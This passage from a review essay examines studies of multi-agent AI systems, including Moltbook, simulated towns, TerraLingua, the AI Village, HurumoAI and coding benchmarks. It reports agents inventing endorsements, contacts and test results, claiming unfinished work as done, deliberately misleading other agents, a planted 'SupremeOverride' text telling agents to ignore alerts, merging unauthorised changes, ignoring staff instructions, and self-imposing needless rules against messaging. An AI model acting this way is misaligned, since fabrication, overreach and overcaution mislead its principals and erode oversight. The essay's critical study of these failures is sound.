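Later studies suggest that Moltbook does differ from Reddit. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) applied the same measures to both platforms and found that Reddit's threads were substantially deeper and its exchanges lasted longer. On Moltbook, the chance of getting a reply was 9.42% within five minutes and 9.82% within an hour, so an agent that got no reply in the first five minutes would probably never get one. Only 2.34% of Moltbook's threads could be paired with similar ones on Reddit, too few for a firm matched comparison. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that Moltbook's comment network consisted mostly of one-way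 broadcasts, while Reddit users answered each other much more often. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes most Moltbook threads as either minimal or wide and shallow.

Zerhoudi and colleagues put reciprocity at 3.3%, against 22% to 60% on human platforms. The human range mixes different measures, since the 22% is the share of mutual followers on Twitter, not a measure of comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that Moltbook's interface made it hard to retrieve deep threads, so their main crawl missed some nested replies. Shekkizhar and Earle regard the 5% figure as solid because three separately collected datasets agree on it, but all three could be missing the same replies if their collectors used the same interface. The true share may well be higher than 5%, but the direct comparisons with Reddit make it unlikely that the crawls missed a large number of long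 conversations.

A few agents also account for much of the activity. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared five topics on both platforms and found participation far more concentrated on Moltbook. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) found that five agents wrote 78.5% of the nested replies in the technology community, and one of them wrote 35.6%. An average over such a community therefore mostly reflects how a few owners configured their agents.

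*MoltGraph* (2026) offers some evidence that agents do influence one another. In one community, comments by each of three agents were followed by comments from other agents in 97.32% of cases, and the paper treats the earlier comments as triggers for the other agents' behaviour. But almost any comment on a busy post will be followed by another. Average delays ran from 26 to 146 minutes, long enough for agents on a 30-minute timer to arrive independently of the first comment. A test of influence would have to compare these posts with similar ones that lacked the first comment.

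### Owners, instructions and people posing as agents

Shekkizhar and Earle had no access to the models or prompts behind the accounts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. It also found that people had bypassed Moltbook's checks to run large spam campaigns. Some of the spam in the judged sample may therefore be weak evidence of what agents do when left alone.

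*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to use timing to separate autonomous posting from human-prompted posting. An agent on a timer posts at regular intervals, and a person who keeps prompting it makes those intervals irregular. After an outage forced agents to log in again, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is consistent with people prompting those accounts, though it can't show who wrote any particular post. The posts that made Moltbook famous, about machine consciousness, new religions and hostility to humans, came overwhelmingly from accounts with strong signs of human prompting. But human prompting doesn't explain the lack of conversation, since the accounts that looked autonomous had 23 times less reciprocity than human social networks.

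Moltbook's own instructions also explain some of the agents' behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the platform's instruction files to date six changes, then compared what agents did before and after each one. Hard limits, such as a cap on posting, changed behaviour at once. Advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic had no visible effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. Posts per day halved after Moltbook redesigned the checklist on 1 March. Other things on the platform were changing at the same time, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the instructions, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents comment because a post interests them.

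When Moltbook agents answered a comment, only 27% of their replies shared no content words with it, half the rate for comments on posts. This weakens the claim that language models can't hold a conversation in a large group, although Shekkizhar and Earle point out that agents that use the reply function may simply be better ones. A checklist that told agents to go back to their threads might have produced more replies, though not necessarily useful ones.

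Researchers can deal with the unknown prompts by deploying agents whose set-up is known, as *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) did. The rules for one of its cautious agents include "When in doubt, do not act." Such an agent may be silent because it is following instructions well.

### Believable behaviour in simulated towns

In a simulation, researchers choose the models and write the prompts, which removes much of this uncertainty. The best-known example is *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), which gave language models a memory, a way to reflect on it and the ability to plan, and placed them in a small virtual town. Over about two simulated days, the agents formed relationships and organised social events that nobody had scripted.

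Later writers describe this behaviour as credible or believable. Believability was a reasonable aim for characters in an interactive world, but it is a judgement about how behaviour looks. A language model is trained on many accounts of people planning parties, so it can produce a plausible one whether or not the simulated town works as a society. In a 2025 review of such simulations, Larooij and Törnberg identified validation as their weak point.

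*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) evaluated a simulated society by its financial records rather than by how believable its agents seemed. The simulation placed 100 agents in a model of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses. Agents could work shifts, buy food and talk to each other, and business owners could set their own prices and wages. The software recorded every payment. In all 91 runs, the total amount of money matched the sum of the agents' balances at every simulated hour, so the researchers could trace money from tourists to businesses and see whether it moved any further.

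It mostly didn't. They compared two-week runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many arrivals:

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.2 |

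Revenue rose by a factor of about 4.6, the product of the next two rows (1.50 × 3.07), because more businesses made sales and each sold more. The small differences in wages and prices could be due to chance. The share of revenue paid out as wages fell from 90% to 20%.

The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, those agents still had 96.7% of the money. Human households typically spend between 20% and 50% of a windfall, although thirteen days is a short time to spend one.

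These agents' purchases went through and appear in the ledger, so they weren't pretending to work. The town would look healthy to anyone checking individual transactions. Only the aggregate figures show that owners hardly ever reacted to a rush of customers. Out of roughly 28,000 tool calls per run, about 18 set a price. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that their menus were partly sticky by design. They didn't test whether owners would raise wages if a prompt reminded them that they could, so the result may reflect what the agents considered more than what they are able to do.

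Two of their smaller findings bear more directly on empty activity. Starting conversations was among the agents' most frequent actions, but 97.2% of invitations failed, usually because of a limit on simultaneous conversations. The researchers chose that limit, but the agents received the same plain error message thousands of times and showed no sign of changing their behaviour. Sending invitations, accepting them and leaving conversations accounted for 79.6% of all failed calls, while calls to the remaining tools failed only 4.0% of the time.

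Agents normally made 1,369 calls per run to write memories, search them or reflect on them. Removing these tools had no detectable effect on any economic outcome, whereas changing the language model affected every outcome measured. The memory test used only six matched pairs of runs, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

### Artifacts that agents can read

*TerraLingua* (2026) tests more directly whether written records have any effect. Twenty agents start on a grid where food is scarce. They can move, eat, share or steal energy, reproduce, and broadcast messages to their neighbours. No agent lives longer than 100 steps. Agents can also leave artifacts, which are short texts that others can read and edit if they find them. One agent's path markers later helped others find food.

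The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for at most 3,000 steps. In the version they call Inert, agents could write artifacts but nobody could see them.

| Version | What was different | Steps the population lasted | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Standard set-up | 1,671.4 | 5.31 |
| Inert | Artifacts invisible once written | 2,250.6 | 3.29 |
| No motivation | Prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,589.8 | 2.33 |
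| Creative | Prompt encourages creativity | 107.8 | 9.62 |

Kozobarich concludes from *TerraLingua* that artifacts matter only when agents reuse them. The group-level results are consistent with this, since signs of collective memory and division of labour were weakest in the Inert version. But part of that difference follows from the design, because agents can't build on documents they can't see. A language model also assigned the labels for these signs, and a group that keeps citing its own guides appears to have a collective memory whether or not the guides are good.

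Populations survived about a third longer when no agent could read the documents. The researchers suggest that agents coped better when they had less to take in. The gap could be partly chance, because each version had only five runs and the runs differed widely, but the results give no sign that a shared library helped agents survive. A document may need to be reused to count as substantive work, but reuse alone isn't enough.

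Some documents seem likely to have harmed the agents that read them. One agent posted a warning that food was sparse in the south after writing in its reasoning that it wanted to mislead the others and clear its path. In another example, an artifact at step 324 contained an alert about a large food source, beginning with the word "CRITICAL". At step 434, an artifact named "SupremeOverride" contained instructions for everyone to disregard such alerts and "Focus solely on collaboration and artifact interaction". This was poor advice because the agents starve when they stop eating.

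The Creative version was the most extreme case. Its agents wrote the most and produced the most complex texts by the researchers' measure, so a reader who judged the societies by their documents would have ranked it first. But the agents neglected foraging and reproduction, and the population died out after 107.8 steps on average, barely longer than a single lifespan.

### A constitution of nearly 10,000 words

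Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, saw rule-making crowd out decisions in much the same way. In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, written with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, Hall describes giving a group of Claude agents a fixed pool of tokens to divide in each session. The agents had different goals and together wanted more tokens than the pool held, so they had to compromise. They could propose policies, debate, amend and vote, and Hall encouraged them to design a constitution as they went along.

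After twelve sessions, the constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000. The agents spent nearly all their debating time on procedural amendments and passed little policy. Their legal language was so dense that they raised concerns about loopholes they could no longer track.

This looks like a clear case of process replacing purpose, but the evidence is a brief description of one experiment. Hall had asked for a constitution, so some of the growth came from following instructions. The description doesn't include the final division of the tokens or a comparison with a group that had no constitution. A long rulebook could be worth having if it prevented deadlock. The main evidence against this one is that those who wrote it had trouble following it.

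Hall's team later ran a legislature live in class, where each student's agent had 100 tokens to spend on buying votes. Many agents paid others that were already voting their way. Hall calls this bribery without strategy, and it seems a good example of an exchange that contributes nothing, since the payment doesn't change the tally. The payments may still have had a use, because the software made every accepted deal binding, so paying a supporter stopped a rival from buying that vote later. To tell whether they protected votes or were wasted, someone would have to check whether rivals were making offers to the same agents. The tokens were worth nothing outside the game, and Hall thinks the agents didn't really care about them.

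*Internal vs. External* makes the kind of comparison that Hall's experiment lacks. Over 180 runs in three simulated environments, it compared constitutions that agents had deliberated over with ones that an automated search had evolved. The evolved rules did significantly better where agents had to act together, but neither kind improved trading between pairs of agents. The study also tested a version of a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot, where each unit contributed was worth only 0.75 units to the group. Cooperation therefore made the group worse off, but the evolved constitution still enforced it and produced the worst results of any method.

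## Agent teams left to run on open-ended goals

Unlike agents in a simulated town, agents in the AI Village can affect the outside world. They have real email accounts and pursue goals such as raising money for charity for days or weeks at a time. Nobody can specify in advance what state the environment should end up in, so most of the evidence consists of case reports by people who read the transcripts. These reports show in detail how a false claim or a pointless routine takes hold in a team, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens.

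### How the AI Village works

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, opened the AI Village in April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours a day. By August 2026 there were 27, each running a different model, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* (2026). Each agent has its own computer, internet access, an email account and a place in the group chat. Staff usually post a new goal on Mondays and then send one to four steering messages a week (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*, 2026). Some early goals ran for more than a month. Viewers could also write in the chat until AI Digest closed it to them in the summer of 2025.

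The agents need a memory because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Every 40 actions or so, the software prompts an agent to write down what to keep. The note goes at the end of a memory file, and the agent starts a new session with only that file and the most recent events in its prompt. When the file gets too long, the agent has to rewrite it in fewer words. The file carries over from one goal to the next.

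### How a rejection became an endorsement

In October 2025, AI Digest asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks which benefits a person may qualify for, and the Claude agents emailed charities about it. Only Heifer International answered. Two of its representatives, one writing to Opus 4.1 and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5, turned the tool down. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky (2025) traced the agents' later claims about the tool through their reasoning, chat, memory and emails.

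| Where the claim appears | What it says about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Heifer's two replies | Heifer declines |
| Sonnet 4.5's reasoning | Heifer declined, but must have read and reviewed the tool |
| Sonnet 4.5's message to the other agents | Heifer declined but "validated" the tool, which counts as "social proof" |
| Opus 4.1's memory | Heifer rejected the tool, and Heifer is social proof |
| Later emails from Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer finds the tool valuable and tested how fast it loads (o3, another agent, had done that) |
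| Email from Haiku 4.5 | Heifer has fully adopted the tool |
| Later emails from Opus 4.1 | Heifer has validated the tool and is "deploying globally" |

In marketing, social proof is evidence that other people already use or trust a product. Kozobarich adds that the agents made a note in memory to include the supposed endorsement in all future outreach. One email claimed that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

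Over two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails about this tool or a word game they built for the next goal. Most contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses, so counting attempted emails would greatly overstate their outreach.

Sonnet 4.5 misread the reply and passed its misreading on to the other agents, which probably explains why so many of them made the same claim about Heifer. But Opus 4.1's memory also contained the rejection, so the correct information was in its prompt when it wrote the false emails. The agents' emails about the word game also became less truthful, usually after five to ten of them, even though no agent had given the others a misleading claim about the game beforehand. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials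 and user numbers. The task of promoting something therefore seems to have been enough to produce false claims.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was on the same team, sent only seven emails. All of them were accurate, but so were the first seven from some of the Claude agents.

### What an agent's summary leaves out

A summary can easily keep a conclusion and lose the doubts that came with it. Suppose an agent concludes that a charity liked its tool but suspects that the reply was automatic. When space runs short, the suspicion is the obvious thing to cut, because the agent needs only the conclusion for its next email. Later rewrites can't restore the suspicion, because the agent is working from the shortened file. If each rewrite kept the suspicion 80% of the time (an invented figure), its chance of surviving five rewrites would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Meanwhile, the agent may have repeated the conclusion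 in the chat, where other agents can copy it into their own files.

Agents can search the Village's history, but they first have to suspect that something is wrong. Kozobarich reports that agents often catch mistakes within a session by checking their action logs, and that this gets much harder once only the conclusion is left. Opus 4.5 similarly said that its memory "preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle."

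The clearest example is in *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026), which compares Gemini 3.1's memory before and after a rewrite. The agent had noticed that agents on some agent-only social media threads were talking in circles, and it sensibly made a list of those threads to avoid. The rewrite kept the list but replaced this ordinary reason with preventing "context collapse within the simulation".

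A false memory does more harm when a whole team acts on it. Tekofsky (2026), in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that the agent o3, which ran on an OpenAI model, often made up placeholder data when it couldn't find real data. Tekofsky thinks it later forgot that the data was fake. When the agents were planning an event, o3 told the others about a contact list of 93 people for it. The list didn't exist, but every agent came to believe in it and lost more than eight hours. Their agreement wasn't evidence that the list existed, because they had all heard about it from o3.

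Agents sometimes change course as soon as a person corrects them. During a fundraiser in 2026, the agents believed for weeks that they only had to beat the previous year's total of $232, which they had taken from one agent's page. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a summary written by a language model, reports that they changed their target when a staff member told them the real total was $1,984.

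Kozobarich reports that on another occasion the agents spent a day looking for a document that had never existed. When people told them so, the agents decided that the people were gaslighting them. Their logs recorded the search but gave no evidence that the document existed.

Agents can come to doubt an accurate record when one of them confidently denies it. In a game with secret saboteurs, Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the group chat that it was one, then denied having done so. Another agent produced the timestamped message, but by the end of the day the group had begun to doubt the log, and the agent that first noticed the confession had apologised for spreading unverified information.

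### Preparation that replaces the goal

The Global Data Mosaic, the scavenger hunt from the first section, grew by steps that each made sense, but none of them depended on whether anyone wanted to take part. As Kozobarich reconstructs it, a hunt needs locations, the locations might need metadata, and the metadata might need a dashboard.

The agents worked on the project during a break between goals in August 2025. According to AI Digest's timeline of the Village, whose entries are written by a language model, they lost two days because only o3 could open the link to a submission form. A person eventually found the right link, but agents using one version of Firefox couldn't type in the form.

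In September 2025, staff set aside a week for debates, but the agents spent much of it reporting bugs. They kept documenting supposed software faults after staff had repeatedly told them to return to debating, and 48% of the faults could not be reproduced. Some of the rest may have been real and useful to report, but staff had asked for debates. Another goal required each agent to test itself on a set of tasks, but o3 took charge of the tracking document and logged the other agents' progress without doing the tasks itself.

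Whether preparation counts as work depends on whether it is later used. *Season 1 Recap* (Tekofsky, 2025) reports that in the Village's first fundraiser, GPT-4.1 wrote many documents that nobody used. Gemini 2.5 Pro also spent time on a side problem, the agents' repeated failure to share files, but it found another service that worked and used it to send the others a banner image for social media.

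The 2026 fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders is a harder case. The agents adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meaning that donors should be able to check where their money went without trusting an agent. When the campaign had raised $115 from three people, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) told a forum that the agents were now publishing the campaign's status in a machine-readable file. When the total reached $205 from five people, the agents posted AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!*, which linked to two donation systems so that readers could confirm the amount.

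Kozobarich thinks the agents put more effort into such checks than into reaching donors. In their defence, people have good reason to distrust a donation link from a bot. After the false emails of 2025, AI Digest had also told the agents not to send unsolicited messages, and it later required them to get approval first. But the agents treated verification as the main obstacle to donations, and with only three donors, a lack of audience seems the likelier explanation.

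### Why agents don't know when to stop

No test shows when an agent has done enough about poverty, whereas a programmer can treat a bug as fixed when the tests pass. The Village's software also keeps prompting agents for another action until the session ends. Agents therefore use substitutes for a test, such as having finished another document or seen another agent sign off. Kozobarich argues that these substitutes can lead agents to carry on too long or stop too early.

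When one agent stops early and announces that it is wrapping up for the day, others often follow. Sonnet 4.5, struggling with technical faults, repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. AI Digest eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents. A reminder gets an agent working again, but it doesn't show whether any useful work remains.

Other agents declare success on work they have barely begun. Opus 4 claimed it had completed more than 50 of the self-tests but had done only a fraction of them, and some of the web pages it produced had no working functions. Opus 4.1 reported winning at mahjong when it hadn't matched a single piece.

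Waiting can also fill a transcript. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile of that agent written by a language model, describes it posting hundreds of nearly identical messages that began "I will wait". In one, the agent wrote, "The only way out is to act, not talk", and then announced that it would wait. AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal* recounts that in May 2025, three agents spent nearly an hour reporting the same error page to one another about 30 times. Each report was accurate, but the team learned nothing new after the first few.

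### A company whose staff are agents

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI in 2025 to see whether agents could run a start-up. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a staff of five agents with job titles, email addresses, phone numbers and Slack accounts. Ratliff was the only human executive and later hired a human intern.

Ash, the agent acting as chief technology officer, once gave a detailed report that mobile performance was up 40%, though no one had done any development work. Kyle, the co-chief executive, claimed a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment, neither of which existed. Anything an agent invented went into its memory, and the agent later recalled it as fact.

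In an interview for Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff recalled agents phoning to describe work they had never done. His impression, not based on a count, was that about 10% of what they said was made up. Even that rate is a heavy burden for a manager who can't tell which statements are false. If each statement had an independent 10% chance of being false, a report with ten statements would contain at least one falsehood 65% of the time. Real fabrications probably cluster, so more reports would be entirely true than this calculation implies. Ratliff still had to keep checking, and found that being the only human executive meant more work.

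The agents couldn't start work without a message to trigger them, so Ratliff let them trigger one another. Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues* quotes his account of what happened next. He asked on Slack how everyone's weekend had been, and the agents claimed to have gone hiking. He joked that this sounded like a company offsite. Over the next two hours, they posted more than 150 messages about dates, venues and how hard various hikes were. The exchange used up $30 of credit before he shut it down.

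A simple model shows how such an exchange can run on. Suppose each message prompts r further messages on average. One remark then leads to an expected total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

messages if r is below 1, and the expected total has no limit if r is 1 or more. With r at 0.5, the average exchange is two messages long, and with r at 0.9 it is ten. When one of five agents posts in a shared channel, four others receive the message, so r reaches 1 if each of them answers just a quarter of the time. A request to stop is also a message and can prompt more replies. Real agents may answer less often as a subject runs out, but these agents had no strong reason to, since every message they received was a signal to act.

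### What the teams achieved

Both projects also produced results that anyone could check outside the transcript. The table lists the main ones from the Village, with results from Tekofsky's figures and most targets from AI Digest's summaries.

| Goal | Result | Target or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity (2025) | $1,984 | Target of $7,000 |
| Celebrate a story with 100 people in person | 23 people at an event in Dolores Park, San Francisco | Viewers helped in the chat |
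| Sell merchandise | About $200 in sales | Best store made $126 profit |
| Run an experiment on human subjects | 39 participants | 126 needed; no control condition |
| Build a readership on Substack | 98 subscribers in a week for the most popular blog | One agent's blog |
| Raise money for charity (2026) | $510 from 17 donors | Target of more than $2,000 |

The experiment had a real effect but almost no value. Although the agents showed persistence in recruiting 39 people, they never set up the different conditions they meant to compare, so the answers couldn't settle their question. The fundraising and the park event did have value, because charities received the donations and people came to the event.

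It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the agents. People watching the Village were the main source of donations in 2025, and viewers in the chat helped the agents when they got stuck. *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities* calculates that each agent raised $8.27 an hour ($1,984 divided by four agents and 60 hours) and guesses that the campaign used resources worth more than it raised. By June 2026, the Village cost about $10,000 a month to run. AI Digest spends that money to learn what agents do, so a loss on the fundraising doesn't make the project a failure, but the donations are no evidence that such a team would cover its own costs.

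It is also unclear whether the agents needed one another. Tekofsky mentions a few experiments in which one agent pursued a Village goal alone and was typically about as effective as the whole group. But the chat helped in a contest to complete as many games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When AI Digest reran the contest without the chat, agents stuck with the first game they tried.

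HurumoAI's agents built a working prototype within three months, in what Rock-Torcivia describes as a highly structured environment. The app, Sloth Surf, is for people who are about to waste time online. They enter what they were going to look at, and an agent browses it for them and emails a summary. By the spring of 2026 the app had what Ratliff called "a decent number of users", but the company had made no money and attracted no investors.

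### How common are these failures?

As a case report, the Heifer emails prove that a failure is possible and show the steps that led to it. We can't use them to estimate how often such failures happen, because people chose to write about them for being striking. A week in which an agent fixed a website without incident is much less likely to get an article. Tekofsky introduces the article about false claims by promising "hilarious" examples, and AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (2026), by two volunteer observers, explains that they watch partly for fun.

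Summarising everything with a language model introduces a different error. According to AI Digest's timeline, Opus 4.1 finished the mahjong game, but Tekofsky reports that it never matched a piece. The timeline also says Opus 4 quickly completed more than 50 tests, but Tekofsky found that it hadn't done most of them. In both cases the summary seems to repeat the agent's own claim. The timeline also reports that charities sent no replies during the poverty goal, omitting both of Heifer's rejections.

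Tekofsky reports that AI Digest searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, or about one in 1,700, where an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so. This rate covers only openly stated intentions, and most of the false claims in this section came without one. AI Digest also tracks requests between agents, and in its record Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to 96% of 450 requests and followed through 88% of the time, which is better than the stories about it would suggest. These figures don't measure whether the requests were worthwhile.

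Better estimates are now possible because AI Digest has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers. It also offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing them, according to its *Interactive AI explainers*. A random sample would avoid the preference for vivid episodes. Someone who read 300 randomly chosen sessions and found no fabricated claims could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of sessions contained one that a careful reader would catch.

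Such a rate would still describe only one Village. It has a single copy of most models, each with its own accumulated memory, so a habit may come from the model or from something that happened to that copy months ago. The software probably doesn't cause most of the failures, because Binksmith found no major difference when a second copy of Opus 4.5 ran for four months on a different system.

### What changed with newer models

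The agents that arrived in late 2025 were clearly better at staying on task. o3 had regularly invented resources and abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets, but as of early 2026, GPT-5.2 had done neither. Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches in a chess tournament, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed eight.

The 2026 fundraiser nevertheless raised about a quarter as much as the one in 2025. Tekofsky attributes this mainly to a smaller human audience, since viewers could no longer join the chat and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The drop therefore doesn't show that the models had got worse. They built 29 campaign pages, a promotional video and two games, and they quickly fixed broken links and a misleading thank-you generator after a supporter pointed them out. But much of their promotion went to other AI agents, which were unlikely to donate.

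More capable agents also produced busywork on a larger scale. An Opus agent joined a small blogging platform for agents and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments, an average of about 56 per post. GPT-5.4 kept searching the Village's history to monitor what was going on, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid new tasks.

Newer agents now catch some of the older ones' mistakes. In November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was helping to build a live map of the world's AI agents, with instructions to merge changes only when authorised. It merged changes that nobody had assigned to it and approved one after checking three of its twelve items. GPT-6 Astra told it several times to stop, and Gemini promised each time to obey. This supervision may have prevented some damage, but it also took up a stronger agent's time.

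Some 2026 models have gone to the other extreme. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models set themselves stricter limits on contacting people than AI Digest had asked for. One of them, Luna, filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, even though its assigned goal was outreach to other AI agents.

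## Whether the finished software or research holds up

When an agent team produces a program, a research report or a mathematical proof, outsiders can judge it without reading the agents' messages. A compiler that can't compile a simple program doesn't work, however confident the team's messages were. Judging the product also suits open-ended jobs better than a state check does, because nobody has to list the required changes beforehand. But the verdict depends on the judge. For software, researchers have used automated tests and the maintainers who decide what goes into a project. For other work, they have used programs that check proofs and experts who apply their own standards.

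It helps if the judge hasn't worked with the agents. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour in a decision, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because the choice was random, independent agreement can't explain a rate that high. More than one answer can be reasonable in such decisions, so this doesn't show that the analysts did bad work, but it does suggest that someone who has worked with a team of agents is a poor choice to assess its output.

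### What passing tests leaves out

SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs that Kim and colleagues used to compare teams with single agents, uses only tests to evaluate fixes. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of a problem that the project's developers have already solved, along with the code from before their fix, and writes its own fix without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the rest of the program still works.

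METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked whether maintainers would accept the fixes that pass. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 fixes for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The fixes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one.

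Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged (added to the official code). The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose fixes were accepted for 34% of the problems would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems, and that maintainers would have merged fixes for about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. If the true figure were 55%, near the bottom of the plausible range, the adjusted average would be about 41%, still around 16 points below the test scores.

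Many rejections were for poor code quality, such as code that was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. These flaws may matter little in a script someone needs only once, but they matter to people who will maintain the code for years. Other fixes broke something elsewhere in the program, and some did not properly solve the original problem. A transcript that ends with "all tests pass" can therefore be accurate even if the bug is still there.

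The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't meet the maintainers' standards. But METR also made approval easier by telling the maintainers not to reject a fix for lacking new tests. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. All five models are now well behind the best ones, so the gap may have changed.

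### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems. The article also announced that OpenAI would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

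In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. An agent that gave its function any other name would fail, even if its code solved the problem, because the tests couldn't start. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features beyond those described. One description mentioned only one repair to a mathematical function, but the original developers had made three repairs together, and the tests checked all three.

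The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score roughly 84%. The best score when OpenAI wrote was 80.9%, so there was little room left for an honest improvement. (Some of the 82 may have been very difficult without being impossible, and OpenAI did not audit the remaining 362.)

METR had estimated that wrongful rejections were rare. Its maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI deliberately looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be concentrated. METR's sample was small and not random.

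OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the answers. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark, all three reproduced some of the original fixes or the wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that introduced the parameter. A fix recalled from training can still be good, but it is poor evidence that the model could repair an unfamiliar program.

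OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and now estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Asking maintainers to review every new model's code would be slow and expensive. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down in advance what they would require before merging a change. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) extends the method to larger tasks and more projects. More than 20 open-source developers contributed, and each spent over 40 hours on every task they built.

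The grading criteria cover correctness and design. Some are blocking criteria, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average:

score = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the result on criterion i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a task has four equally weighted criteria, one of which is blocking. A change that meets the blocking criterion and two others scores 0.75, but one that meets only the three non-blocking criteria scores zero.

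Many of the criteria cover requirements that the prompt doesn't state. For example, the user may report a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in another. A careful developer would look for the second bug, but an agent that fixes only the first can truthfully say it has done what the user asked. Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the prompt specifies the features, the exceptions and the required speed-up.

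At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. This figure is an average that includes partial marks and zeros, so it is not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. If every attempt counts equally, at least 49.1% of attempts must have passed all the blocking criteria, since no attempt can score more than 1, and the true share is probably higher.

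A fixed list of criteria is more consistent than the maintainers in METR's study, but it can miss faults that nobody foresaw. Maintainers miss faults too. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition often found subtle errors in the merged changes when it reviewed them. One automated audit found a security hole in code that a project had already accepted.

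Outsiders haven't been able to assess FrontierCode fully. *FrontierCode 1.1*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's benchmark catalogue, labels the previous version "Not enough info". The catalogue labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

### A compiler and a web browser

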